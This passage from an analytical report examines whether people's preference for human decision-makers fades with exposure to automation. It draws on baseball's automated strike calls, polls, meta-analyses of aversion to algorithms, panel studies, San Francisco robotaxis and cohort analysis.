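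Some players changed their minds after using the system. The relief pitcher Tayler Saucedo wrote that he had always been against ABS until he experienced it in 2025, and that he felt it also made umpires better. By the middle of the first full season, most players at the All-Star Game were positive about it, according to KTOP-AM's *MLB stars praise ABS for more than just accuracy* (2026). The pitcher Dylan Cease called it entertaining and said he had "just accepted" it. Stars at a league press conference are not a random sample, but their remarks fit with the surveys. The players had come to accept a right of appeal, which gave them a power over the umpire's decision that they had never had before.

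#### Fans did not warm to it in advance

In the summer of 2022, 48% of baseball fans supported an automated ball-strike system and 36% did not, according to Morning Consult's *Baseball Fans Are Open to the Idea of Robot Umpires* (2022). The Seton Hall Sports Poll then followed opinion for three years. The table combines the figures in Seton Hall Sports Poll's *Major League Baseball Popularity Grows for the New Season* (2025) with those in Seton Hall Sports Poll's *Strong Support for World Baseball Classic and 2026 MLB Season* (2026):

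| Date | What the question asked | Baseball fans in favour | All adults in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Agree with an electronic strike zone for all pitches | 52% | 37% |
| 2024 | The same | 48% | 37% |
| March 2025 | Would like to see ABS in the regular season | 47% | 34% |
| October 2025 | Looking forward to ABS in 2026 | 45% | 28% |
| March 2026 | The same | 42% | 22% |

Changes in wording make it hard to establish the pollsters' conclusion that support is waning and the novelty is wearing off. A person can agree with a rule without looking forward to it, so the later questions were harder to say yes to. The system itself also changed, from one that called every pitch to one that settled disputes. Only the last two polls used nearly the same question. Between them, support among fans fell by 3 points, which is no more than the margin of error for the whole sample, and the margin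 for fans alone is wider. The 6-point fall among all adults is harder to dismiss, though it may mean only that people who don't watch baseball had lost interest in the subject.

At the least, support did not grow as the technology moved from the minor leagues to spring training and onto television. The league's commissioner, Rob Manfred, nevertheless called fans' reactions in spring 2025 "overwhelmingly positive", according to theScore's *Manfred*. He may have been right about the crowds who saw it in use. Scripps News reports that a different survey, of 2,000 Americans in 2026, found 38% in favour of ABS, 20% against and 42% unsure. In the same survey, 25% wanted more automation in sport generally and 43% did not.

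Fans' tolerance for human mistakes hardly changed. In March 2025, 76% of baseball fans in a Seton Hall poll said they accepted human error as part of umpiring, and a year later 73% did. In the 2026 poll, 45% of fans opposed reviewing every pitch and 31% supported it.

#### What the first season changed

Players made 10,557 challenges in the 2026 regular season, or 4.35 per game, according to the Associated Press' *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (2026). The cameras overturned 5,686 of the challenged calls (54%). Catchers succeeded in 59% of their challenges, batters in 49% and pitchers in 40%. Players challenge only the calls they think are wrong, so the 54% doesn't measure how often umpires err. Teams throw nearly 300 pitches in a game, so the cameras decided fewer than two in every hundred.

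In each game, therefore, the scoreboard showed the crowd two or three calls that the umpire had got wrong. Seeing these errors corrected may make fans content with the present arrangement, or it may make them wonder why the cameras don't make every call, as they now do at Wimbledon. Fans who spoke to Newsday expected ABS to become normal, as replay challenges did after 2014 and the pitch clock did after 2023. Arizona Diamondbacks manager Torey Lovullo told Cronkite News that he could no longer imagine baseball without instant replay. But someone can consider replay normal and still want an umpire. The Seton Hall series ended just before the season started, so it can't show whether a summer of challenges changed what fans want.

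### Musicians, waiters and the human touch

The economist Adam Ozimek uses history to argue that some demand for humans will last. He argues that people still do some jobs that machines could have taken over long ago because customers value what he calls the human touch. Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895. It played music from a paper roll and needed a person only to pump the pedals. Recorded music went on sale at about the same time. Hotels and bars still hire pianists, and more than 200,000 people in the United States work as musicians or composers, more than at any time since 1850.

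When films with recorded sound arrived in 1927, musicians feared for the jobs of orchestra players who accompanied silent films, and their union set up a Music Defense League to campaign against "canned music". Ozimek concedes that they were right about those jobs, which no longer exist. He thinks the human touch survives where people value it enough, but that better or cheaper automation can outweigh it elsewhere.

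Ozimek's employment figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because it is a number of people and not a share of the workforce. The country has about 15 times as many people as in 1850, so the number of musicians could reach a record even as their share of the workforce fell. The figure also includes composers and others whose work reaches listeners mostly through recordings. The decline of the player piano isn't good evidence that people prefer a human pianist either, because the gramophone and the radio, which are also machines, did much to cause it. Ozimek's argument is supported by the fact that people pay to hear a mediocre band in a bar when they could hear the best recordings ever made almost for free. But they are also paying for the company and the occasion, so the price of the evening is an upper limit on what they pay for human playing.

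Ozimek's other main example is the waiter. The restaurant chain Chili's introduced tablets for ordering and paying at 125 of its restaurants in 2013, and he writes that the job has "on paper" been fully automated since then. Yet 1.9 million Americans still work as waiters, slightly below the peak, and government forecasters expect a decline of only 1% over the next decade. But tablets do only part of the job. At the Olive Garden, he saw customers order on a tablet while a waiter looked after them, and restaurants would need staff for some of that work, such as carrying plates, even if no customer cared about human contact. His observation that expensive restaurants use fewer tablets and more staff is more persuasive, because their customers could easily choose less service for less money.

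From this he infers that the human touch is a "normal good", one that people buy more of as they get richer. He says the evidence is scarce, and in Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Human Touch* (2026), a podcast about the essay, he adds that the human touch varies so much from job to job that it is hard to measure. If he is right, the control premium could grow in dollar terms while tastes stay the same. A diner who pays $5 extra for a waiter today might pay $10 once her income has doubled, because $10 then means no more to her than $5 does now. Researchers who measure the premium in dollars over several decades would have to adjust for income, or they would mistake the effect of rising incomes for a growing attachment to humans.

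### Chess players and airline pilots

In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Afterwards he wondered whether professional chess would survive, and thought its future might lie in teams of a human and a computer. Computers have since become so strong that it is unclear whether a human adds anything to such a team, but chess between humans has thrived. Players may not consult a computer, and an accusation that someone did is a scandal.

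Chess is the clearest case in which better machines did not weaken people's preference for watching humans. But chess audiences, like those for live music, want to see what a person can achieve and lose nothing when the performer makes a mistake, whereas a patient can lose a great deal when a doctor does. Chess and live music are therefore weak evidence about whether people will keep wanting humans to make decisions that affect them.

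Airline passengers' lives depend on the crew. In the 1950s, a long-haul crew could include a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Better equipment made those three extra jobs unnecessary one after another. Pilots in the United States fought to keep a third crew member until 1981, when a presidential task force found that a crew of two was safe. Autopilots now do most of the flying in cruise, but large airliners still carry two pilots.

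Airliners still have two pilots because regulators require them, not because passengers have insisted on it. No airline can offer cheaper tickets for flights with one pilot, so passengers have never had to choose between a lower fare and a second pilot. Safety experts and pilots' unions defend the rule. A 2025 study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concluded that, with present cockpits, leaving one pilot alone at the controls during cruise could not be shown to be as safe as having two. A rule like this can keep humans in place for decades, or be repealed, regardless of whether the public's preference for them is growing, fading or absent.

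### Nuclear power as a test of familiarity

American opinion on nuclear power suggests that familiarity alone is not enough to make people warm to a technology. Nuclear power does not replace a human decision-maker, so it tests only that one idea. The first American nuclear power station for civilian use started up in 1957. In Gallup's polls, support for nuclear energy among American adults was 62% in 2010, 44% in 2016 and 61% in 2025. The technology became more familiar throughout, so familiarity can't account for both the fall and the recovery. Accidents, changes in energy prices and worries about the climate are more likely explanations. They affect opinion at all ages at about the same time, which makes them *period effects*.

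One weakness of this test is that most people never see a reactor. Electricity from one is the same as any other, so people become more familiar with the debate about nuclear power than with reactors themselves. Many people may encounter automated decisions about loans or benefits in the same way. An applicant sees the result and reads about scandals in the news, but has little contact with the system that made the decision.

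### What the accepted machines have in common

In the cases where a machine took over and people came to accept it, they kept more than the word "automated" suggests:

| Case | What the machine took over | What people kept | How long the change took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifts | Moving the car and the doors | The choice of floor | About 50 years from the first push-button lifts to wide use in large buildings |
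| Metro trains | Driving | Staff in a control room | Still under way after more than 40 years |
| Auto-GCAS | The last seconds before a crash | All other flying, and an off switch | About 30 years to enter service, then about three to win pilots' trust |
| Tennis | In or out | A chair umpire for everything else | 19 years from the first challenges at a Grand Slam to Wimbledon |
| Baseball | Disputed pitches | The umpire's other calls, and the choice to challenge | Five years of tests before the first season |

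In each of these cases, people agreed on what a good result was. The lift should stop level with the floor, the jet should miss the mountain, and the ball was in or out. Errors came to light quickly, so people had good evidence for updating their views of how well the machines worked. None of the machines had to weigh one person's interests against another's or decide whether to show mercy. Where officials must interpret a rule, as with handball in football, sport has left the decision to humans, and people still argue about the results. Reading an X-ray is like making a line call, because a later diagnosis can often show who was right, but people disagree about the right criminal sentence even when they know everything about the case.

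Acceptance also seems to have depended on more than time. Pilots changed their minds after seeing other pilots' lives saved, landlords saved on wages, and people in tennis had 14 years of corrected calls to learn from. VAR and nuclear power show that people can live with something for years without coming to accept it. In none of these cases can the effect of habituation be separated from the effects of lower costs, better performance or new rules.

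The choice of cases also distorts the picture, because people still use the machines that succeeded and have mostly forgotten those that failed. In 1950 the Brooklyn Dodgers tried out an electric device that judged balls and strikes with mirrors and lenses. It did not really work, and hardly anyone would mention it today if cameras had not eventually managed the task. In the podcast, Ozimek recalls that a bar near him where customers poured their own beer from a machine went out of business after a few years. Suppose that inventors offered 20 machines to replace people, and the public accepted 8 and rejected 12. A historian who knows of all 8 successes but only 2 of the failures will conclude that people accepted 8 machines out of 10, when the true figure was 8 out of 20.

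Ozimek's list may have the opposite bias. He looks for jobs that survived although a machine could do them, so he is more likely to overlook jobs that vanished, such as the cinema musician's. A fair count would start from a list of machines drawn up when they were new, before anyone knew whether they would replace people.

Even a complete list would leave the problem of finding out what people thought at the start. Regular opinion polls began only in the 1930s, too late to record views from before the first push-button lifts or player pianos. Later accounts of early fear or hostility draw on newspaper stories, advertisements and statements by unions, which had an interest in the outcome. Baseball is the exception, with polls from four years before the first automated call in a regular-season game. Its pollsters could measure drift in opinion by asking the same question, in the same words,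 for the next ten years.

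## What repeated use of AI does to the willingness to hand over decisions

People's aversion to AI has shrunk across two decades of experiments. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people, comparing reactions to an AI with reactions to a human in the same role. They expressed each result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two average reactions divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual reactions vary. A negative *d* means people reacted less favourably to the AI. The average was −0.21, which is about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

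Individual results varied widely around this average, from −2.43 to 1.66. If the underlying effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favour the AI. Aversion was weak in operations and management (−0.12), stronger in law and public safety (−0.45), and strongest in transport (−0.80), though the transport figure is based on only seven results.

The change over time looks like this:

| Year of publication | All results | Judgments, such as of competence | Feelings | Behaviour |
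|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015–2019 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| 2020 or later | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

In the most recent experiments, people judged AI about as favourably as humans, but their feelings and behaviour still slightly favoured humans. This pattern would be expected if people had updated their beliefs about AI but kept part of their control premium. It is only weak evidence, because the results for judgements, feelings and behaviour come from partly different experiments, and the gap in behaviour also shrank.

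*Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Valenzuela's university, Esade, says that resistance has declined especially since 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. The data can hardly show this, because the newest experiments in the collection were published in 2023 and researchers must have run most of them before ChatGPT existed.

A trend across experiments also doesn't show that any individual changed. Each experiment tested different people, and the topics changed too. Suppose aversion is always −0.5 for decisions in courts and hospitals and −0.1 for decisions in business. If three-quarters of the early experiments are about courts and hospitals, their average is −0.4. If only a quarter of the later experiments are, the average halves to −0.2, even though nobody has changed their mind. AI also improved over the same years, so even a person with fixed tastes might have reacted better to a system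 from 2022 than to one from 2012.

Some of the results come closer to measuring a premium. When researchers described the AI as performing as well as the human, people still favoured the human (*d* = −0.23). When they described the AI as better, the effect was too close to zero to be sure of any aversion (*d* = −0.11). But 275 of the 440 results come from experiments that didn't specify how the two compared, and participants there may have expected the human to do better. Only 52 results come from experiments that gave participants a material reason to answer truthfully.

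A second meta-analysis covered 163 studies and more than 80,000 people. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), it found that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human and that the decision needn't be tailored to them personally. Experience of good AI could persuade people of the first without changing their minds about the second. Aversion was also stronger in countries with more internet use and more education, which fits poorly with the idea that familiarity with technology reduces it. The two meta-analyses differ on robots. Zehnle and her co-authors found that aversion to robots was the strongest, at −0.83, while the second team found that people were more favourable to AI with a physical body.

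### The same Americans, six times in ten months

To find out whether individuals change, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a research institute in Tübingen, Germany, recruited Americans online and surveyed them six times from September 2024 to July 2025, according to its *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*.

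According to an article abstract on the WRKdefined Podcast Network, participants became less willing over those ten months to hand tasks to AI and to disclose information to it. Willingness stayed fairly stable for professional writing but dropped markedly in personal contexts. The abstract doesn't give the size of the fall or name the institute, though it describes a six-wave American study of the same length and size. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* describes how the team would test whether changes in a person's trust come before changes in delegation, but reports no results.

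The meaning of the fall depends on the tasks. Participants said how much AI help they wanted with eight pieces of writing. IWM's *Database API Reference* lists professional ones, such as a job application and a summary of a business meeting, and personal ones, such as a condolence card and a birthday invitation. Someone who insists on writing her own condolence card wants the words to be hers because the card is supposed to show that she took the trouble. This wish differs from wanting a human judge, and it may be more or less durable.

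In *Handing over the Pen*, Luther and Kimmerle analysed the first survey and found that participants wanted more help from AI if they considered it trustworthy and humanlike. Whether they considered it intelligent made no significant difference once the analysis accounted for those other perceptions.

About half the participants dropped out, and dropout can create an apparent trend even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose half of a panel rates its willingness to delegate at 3 and the other half at 2, so the average is 2.5. If 70% of those who answered 3 and 30% of those who answered 2 leave, the average falls to 2.3.

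Henestrosa (2025), in *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set*, counts 1,007 participants in the first survey and 514 in the last, while Ehrhardt gives 434 for the last. According to IWM's *Data for the HMC (Human Machine Communication) project*, the team at first invited only people who had answered the previous survey, but from the fourth survey on it invited everyone who had answered the first. This change probably explains the difference, with Ehrhardt counting only the people who answered every survey.

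It is hard to tell which way dropout biased the result. The share of participants who used AI rose from 76% to 89%. If that happened partly because non-users left, the remaining group should have been keener on AI, and dropout would have made any fall look smaller. But those who stayed were also slightly older, less educated and poorer on average, which might have had the opposite effect. Comparing each person with their own earlier answers removes most of this problem, though people who left may have changed differently from those who stayed.

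People can use AI more without becoming more willing to hand decisions to it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) describes 114 people whose average self-rated dependence on AI rose from 6.01 to 6.87 in a little over a year. Over the same period, both their positive and their negative attitudes to AI weakened. This is what we would expect from habituation, and these people apparently came to depend on AI more without growing more enthusiastic about it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that reliance depends on things other than trust, such as the wish to save time. A person short of time may let AI write more of her emails even though she wishes it wrote fewer.

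### Managers who split and analysts who converged

An average can also conceal that some people become more willing to delegate while others become less so. Researchers followed 875 store managers as they decided how much to delegate to an AI system. They used a hidden Markov model, which treats each manager as being in one of several unobserved states of willingness and estimates from the managers' choices which state each is in and how likely they are to move to another. Managers who recognised what the AI could do delegated more over time, while the others tended to reduce its role.

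The researchers describe a feedback loop in which managers' willingness to delegate affects how they assess the AI, and that assessment affects their willingness. This could happen, for instance, because a manager who keeps overruling the AI seldom finds out when it would have been right. Suppose all the managers start by delegating half their decisions. If half of them move to 70% and the rest to 30%, the average stays at 50%, and a survey that reports only averages will show no effect of experience.

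Managers who were highly willing to hand over decisions also tended to perform better. This may be because the AI helped them, or because good managers are quicker to recognise a useful tool.

In *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence*, Lee, Cho and colleagues ran six studies of three sessions each, in which people rated companies' credit with advice from an AI that outperformed them. With experience, users' first estimates moved closer to the AI's advice. When the two were far apart, users revised their estimates by more points but moved a smaller share of the distance. For example, a user who is 10 points away from the AI might move 5 points, or half the distance, while one who is 40 points away might move 12, or less than a third. Extra information usually pulled people away from the AI, unless that information was close to the AI's advice.

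A count of delegated decisions would miss the first of these effects, because the human still makes every rating even though her judgment has come to resemble the AI's. She may have learned something from a good AI or picked up errors from a bad one, and in either case she is formally just as much in control.

### Learning from feedback whom to trust

Early research suggested that long use would reduce people's trust in algorithms more than their trust in humans. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human after the same mistake, and every system eventually errs in front of its users. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) proposes that people also judge AI by what humans find hard. Someone who sees a chatbot miscount the letters in "strawberry" may conclude that it can't be trusted with anything harder, although it may beat humans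 at tasks they find difficult.

Most evidence of this kind came from one-off choices. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five experiments with 1,351 people who had money at stake. In the first, experienced participants wrote advice for others on choosing between lotteries with undisclosed odds. Their advice favoured options that do better most of the time, even when worse on average. Suppose one option always pays $10, and the other pays $9 nine times out of ten and $30 the tenth time. The first pays more nine times out of ten, but the second pays $11.10 on average.

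In the other four experiments, participants made repeated choices with the help of both this human advice and advice from an algorithm. Some algorithms recommended the option with the highest average payoff, and others recommended the option that was better most of the time. Participants learned to prefer whichever adviser, human or machine, favoured the option that was usually better, and this often reversed their initial preference. The effect depended on how easily they could tell which adviser was right more often.

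An initial preference for human advice can therefore disappear within one experiment. But the participants learned from how often an adviser was right and neglected how serious each error was. An adviser that is nearly always right and occasionally disastrously wrong would do well in this kind of experiment, whether it was an automated system or a human.

Delegation also depends on how people judge their own ability. In a classic account from automation research, which *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* takes up, people decide whether to delegate by comparing their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves. They may delegate more because they have come to doubt themselves, perhaps after losing practice, even if their opinion of the machine and their desire for control have not changed.

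### Personal conversations with AI

The panel's participants reportedly grew more reluctant to use AI for personal matters, but two experiments in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) found the opposite. People who had shared their emotions with an AI became more likely to choose an AI over a human for the next such conversation. They made that choice right after talking to the AI, so the shift may not have lasted.

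*Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over several sessions with a chatbot. They found it more competent and more useful each time, felt closer to it and told it more about themselves, whether or not the researchers had personalised it. This also seems to contradict the panel study, in which people became less willing to disclose things about themselves, but those questions were about AI in general. People can confide in a chatbot they know while becoming warier of others.

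People can grow comfortable with an AI system and still want to make some decisions themselves. In *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten people spent two days organising a simulated series of university seminars with an AI that proposed plans and drafted emails. Participants became more comfortable with handing over work and relied on the system more, but they still wanted to make the decision themselves when something unexpected came up, such as a speaker asking to appear by video. The system turned their corrections into rules for later cases, so it suited them better on the second day. The experiment therefore can't show whether they became more comfortable because they got used to the system or because they noticed that it had improved.

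### Driverless cars, feared nationally and accepted locally

Driverless cars are the best real-world case, because people in a few American cities have shared the streets with them for years, while most of the country knows them only from the news. Since 2016 AAA, the American motoring organisation, has asked drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle. The share who said yes was 75% in 2016 and 63% in late 2017. It rose to 73% in April 2018, a few weeks after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. It fell to 54% by 2021, rose to 68% in 2023 and was 61% in 2025, when only 13% said they would trust such a vehicle.

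Fear did not decline steadily over nine years of news coverage. The jump in 2018 looks like a period effect, and it fits belief updating better than habituation because a fatal crash is evidence about safety.

In San Francisco, by contrast, support for driverless taxis rose. In September 2023, a poll by GrowSF, a local political group, found that 44% of the city's voters supported having them there. The month before, the state had allowed two companies, Cruise and Waymo, to charge for rides at any hour, over the city's objections. In October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who had been hit by another vehicle, and Cruise soon stopped operating. Waymo carried on and opened its service to everyone in the city in June 2024. By July 2025, GrowSF found 67% in support.

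Support in San Francisco rose by 23 points in about two years, while the share of drivers across the country who were afraid fell by 7 points. The comparison is rough because the two polls asked different questions and GrowSF is an advocacy group. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that living among the cars changed opinion beyond the national trend.

That effect could have come about in several ways. Residents may have updated their beliefs, because they could see that the cars stopped for pedestrians, and Waymo was publishing figures that showed far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause. Mere exposure may have made empty driving seats less strange. Reactance may also have faded, since the first poll took place during a political fight over permits, when reactance should have been strongest, and by 2025 the cars were an established fact. Some people remained opposed, and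 in February 2024 a crowd in the city's Chinatown set fire to a Waymo car.

In spring 2025, the price-comparison company Obi found that the average ride in San Francisco cost about $20 with Waymo and less than $16 with Uber. Passengers who chose Waymo paid nearly $5 more to travel without a human driver, so their control premium seems to have been negative. But they were also paying for privacy and a car that drives predictably, and those who wanted a human driver took an Uber. The fares show that some people place little value on a human driver, but not how many do or whether they used to feel differently.

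*Adopting AI* (2023) argues that delegating a task to a machine should be easier for people who have already delegated it to someone else, such as the driver of a ride-sharing car. A robotaxi replaces a driver the passenger already relied on, while a private driverless car takes over the driving from its owner. San Francisco's experience is therefore better evidence about whether people want some human in charge than about whether they want to be in charge themselves. National surveys that ask about self-driving vehicles in general don't separate the two.

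### Why the results differ, and which of them concern the premium

Much of the disagreement between these findings could be explained if repeated use mainly gives people evidence about how well AI works. The lottery players received quick, clear feedback and followed whichever adviser looked better. The store managers judged the same kind of system differently, and their willingness to rely on it diverged accordingly. San Franciscans watched the cars work. Someone using AI to write a condolence card, however, gets no score to learn from and may realise only after several attempts that the result doesn't sound like her. First use may also correct exaggerated fears, while later use reveals limits. That would explain why a single conversation with an AI made people more willing to have another, while a panel in which three-quarters already used AI became more reluctant. Nobody has tested this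 explanation directly.

On this reading, most of the research measures how people update their beliefs. The lottery experiments do this almost by design, because their feedback is about which adviser is better. The credit-rating studies also show users learning from a system that outperforms them. General questions about willingness or fear, like those in the IWM panel and the AAA surveys, cannot separate beliefs from tastes. The experiments that described the AI and the human as equally good come closest to measuring a premium for human decisions, but they measured it only once per person. None of these studies measured what the same people would give up for a human decision before and after long use of AI, while their beliefs about performance stayed the same.

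The survey of 289 American adults by Wheeler and colleagues comes close to separating the two in one respect. Respondents said how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire task). Those who had used AI for that task before scored 0.16 points higher, after the researchers adjusted for trust in the AI, expected savings, general attitude to AI and other factors. In a second analysis, their odds of choosing a higher level of automation were 1.42 times as high. If 50% of people who had never used AI for a task wanted it to do a lot of that task, this ratio would imply that 59% of those who had used it wanted the same.

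The comparison is between people with equal trust in the AI, so better opinions of its performance don't fully explain the link with prior use. A smaller premium is one possible explanation for the rest. The link was specific to use for the particular task. How often people used chatbots in general made no significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity alone makes people want humans less.

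The survey can't show that use caused the difference. People who already want to hand over a task are more likely to try AI on it, which would produce the same link even if using AI changed nobody. People who tried AI and stopped because they disliked it still count as having used it, which makes the link weaker than it would be among people who kept using it. Use may also change how much people trust AI, and if it does, the 0.16 leaves out part of the effect of use because it is adjusted for trust. The respondents had all used AI before, 62% of them had a positive attitude to it, and they were asked about imagined systems, so their answers had no consequences for them. To find out whether use or willingness came first, researchers would have to assign AI use at random, as in the imagined trial with the clinic's X-rays.

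## Generational change, and what younger people think of AI

A population can lose its preference for human control even if nobody changes their mind. As older people die and younger people reach adulthood, the average preference weakens if the younger people care less about having a human decide. This is called *cohort replacement*, where a cohort is the people born in the same span of years. Many people expect the preference for human control to fade this way, because a generation that grows up with automated decisions may find them normal.

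### How fast replacement can work

Suppose 60% of today's adults insist on a human judge, but only 40% of the people now reaching adulthood do. Suppose also that 2% of adults die each year and the same number of young people turn 18. The share who insist then changes each year by

0.02 × (40 − 60) = −0.4 percentage points.

After 25 years, half the original adults are gone, and the share of adults who insist on human control is 50%, halfway between the original adults' 60% and the younger cohorts' 40%. After 50 years the share reaches 40% and stops falling, unless later cohorts are even less likely to insist on it.

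How fast the share of adults who insist on a human judge falls depends on the views of both the people who die and the newcomers who replace them. If 70% of the oldest adults insist on one, the share at first falls by 0.6 points a year. If newcomers are more likely to insist on one than the people who die, the share rises.

Replacement also changes opinion slowly. Even if none of the newcomers insisted on a human judge, the share of people who do would fall by only 1.2 points a year. Replacement can shift any opinion by at most 2 points a year, and only if everyone who died held the opinion and every newcomer rejected it. So when a poll moves by 10 points in two years, most of the movement must come from living people who changed their minds or from a change in the poll itself.

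### Telling age, period and generation apart

A forecast of this kind assumes that young people will keep their present views. They might not, depending on why their views differ from older people's. Bell (2020), in *Age Period Cohort analysis*, sets out three kinds of effect. An *age effect* comes with growing older. People might want a human doctor more at 70 than at 25, for example, because they are ill more often. A *period effect* reaches all ages at once, as when the Watergate scandal lowered Americans' trust in government. A *cohort effect* is a lasting difference between people born at different times. Bell's example is diet, which could improve across a population because each new generation learns healthier habits in childhood, even if no individual's diet improves.

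A single survey cannot separate age effects from cohort effects. If 55% of 40-year-olds and 50% of 30-year-olds insist on a human judge, the gap could exist because people grow more insistent as they age or because people born earlier have always been more insistent.

Repeating the survey helps less than one might expect. Suppose researchers ask again ten years later and get these results:

| Survey year | Aged 30 | Aged 40 |
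|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 55% |
| 2040 | 45% | 50% |

People born in 2000 were 30 in the first survey and 40 in the second, and 50% of them insisted on a human judge both times. The four survey figures fit at least two explanations. One is pure cohort replacement, in which people keep their views for life and each cohort insists less than the one born ten years before. Another is that cohorts do not differ at all, but ageing by ten years raises the share who insist by 5 points, and events between 2030 and 2040 lowered it by 5 points in every age group.

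The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If the events that lowered everyone's preference for human control ended in 2040, the second explanation implies that the decline would end too. Under the first, the decline would continue for decades as younger, less insistent cohorts replaced older ones.

More surveys would not settle the matter, because a person's age always equals the survey year minus the birth year. Suppose the share changes by *a* points for each year of age, *p* points for each calendar year and *c* points for each later year of birth. Anyone can add a number *v* to *a*, subtract it from *p* and add it to *c* without altering a single prediction, since the adjustments sum to

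*v* × (age − survey year + birth year) = *v* × 0.

Infinitely many combinations therefore fit the data equally well. If researchers knew one of the three trends, they could work out the other two, but that knowledge has to come from outside the survey. Bell argues that statistical methods that seem to need no assumption about the trends rely on a hidden one.

Some combinations are still more believable than others. *Thoughts on new statistical procedures for age-period-cohort analyses* (2009) describes a hypothetical case in which Americans become 1% more likely to be Democrats each year, while each year of ageing and each later year of birth makes them 1% more likely to be Republicans. These trends would cancel exactly, so the data would show no differences by age, year or birth cohort. It is more believable that there were no trends than that three large ones cancelled out. The problem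 affects only steady trends, so researchers can still identify a sudden jump at all ages, such as the rise in fear of driverless cars after the fatal crash in 2018.

For this reason, the polling organisation Pew Research Center will compare generations only when it has data on them at the same stage of life. Today's young adults are compared with earlier young adults, not with today's pensioners. This holds age constant, though a difference could still come from the times rather than the generation.

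### When attitudes settle

Cohort replacement matters most if people form their views early and then keep them. *Aging and Susceptibility to Attitude Change* (Krosnick and Alwin, 1989) tested two versions of this idea. The *impressionable years* hypothesis holds that openness to change is high in late adolescence and early adulthood, then drops sharply and stays low. The *increasing persistence* hypothesis holds that people become gradually more resistant to change throughout their lives. The paper used repeated surveys of the same American voters between 1956 and 1980, and its results favoured the impressionable years hypothesis.

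If that applies to automation, what people experience at about 20 should affect their attitudes more than what they experience at 50. Early experience can have lasting effects, as it did for East Germans, who years after reunification still expected more of the state than West Germans did.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, examined how often adults change their minds for good. They used 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which asked the same Americans the same questions three times over four years. Suppose someone says yes the first time and no the second. If she has changed her mind for good, she should say no again the third time. If she has a settled view but sometimes answers differently, her third answer is as likely to match the first as the second. So lasting change shows up only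 when more than half of the people who switch keep their new answer.

One question was whether a woman pregnant after a rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys, and 147 of those gave the new answer again in the third. Chance alone would have produced about 129. The extra 18 people are less than 1% of the sample, yet this question showed more lasting change than three-quarters of the others. Of the 183 questions, 75 showed no sign of lasting change, and none showed it in more than 5% of the sample. A later analysis of more than 500 questions from the same survey gave even stronger evidence that people settle their views before adulthood.

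The evidence for the impressionable years hypothesis is weaker. Among the 108 questions with some lasting change, only 22 showed a consistent difference by age. Younger people changed more on most of those, but older people changed more on eight. On some questions, such as whether most people can be trusted, all evidence of lasting change disappeared after age 30.

Kiley and Vaisey's method also has a limitation that matters for AI. If an event moves everyone's answers in the same direction, the model treats the shift as background rather than individual change. Four years is also a short time in which to observe change. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer panels that adults' attitudes do change after major life transitions, and proposes a model in which early experience has a lasting effect but later change remains possible.

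Opinions about AI may be an exception to the pattern of adults keeping their views. Kiley and Vaisey found the most lasting change on the question about confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. This was largely because a new president had taken office between two of the surveys, so people were answering the same question about a different administration. What "AI" refers to has changed at least as much since 2021. All six questions about gay rights also showed lasting change, at a time when the subject was constantly in the news, as AI is now. But whether a machine may sentence a person to prison is a moral question, more like the ones about abortion and civil liberties, on which most adults kept their views. General feelings about AI could therefore shift considerably within a few years while convictions about particular decisions hardly change.

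### Young Americans use AI as much and like it less

Gallup surveyed 1,572 Americans aged 14 to 29 in February and March 2026, and its report *The AI Paradox* (2026) describes them becoming less comfortable with AI. This is the opposite of what we would expect if growing up with a technology made people comfortable with it. According to Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026), the share who said AI made them excited fell from 36% to 22% in a year, the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%, and the share who felt angry rose from 22% to 31%. The share who felt anxious stayed at about 42%.

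Gen Z did not use AI less. In 2026, 22% used it daily and another 29% weekly. The Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026), a press release from one of the survey's sponsors, describes this 51% as a rise of four points, while Gallup calls use statistically unchanged. Both can be right, because the margin of error for a change between two surveys of this size is about 5 points. The changes in excitement, hope and anger are well outside that margin.

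Feelings differ greatly between those who use AI every day and those who never do:

| AI makes me … | Daily users | Never use it | Everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 69% | 28% | 49% |
| Excited | 44% | 4% | 22% |
| Hopeful | 38% | 2% | 18% |
| Anxious | 28% | 60% | 42% |
| Angry | 18% | 59% | 31% |

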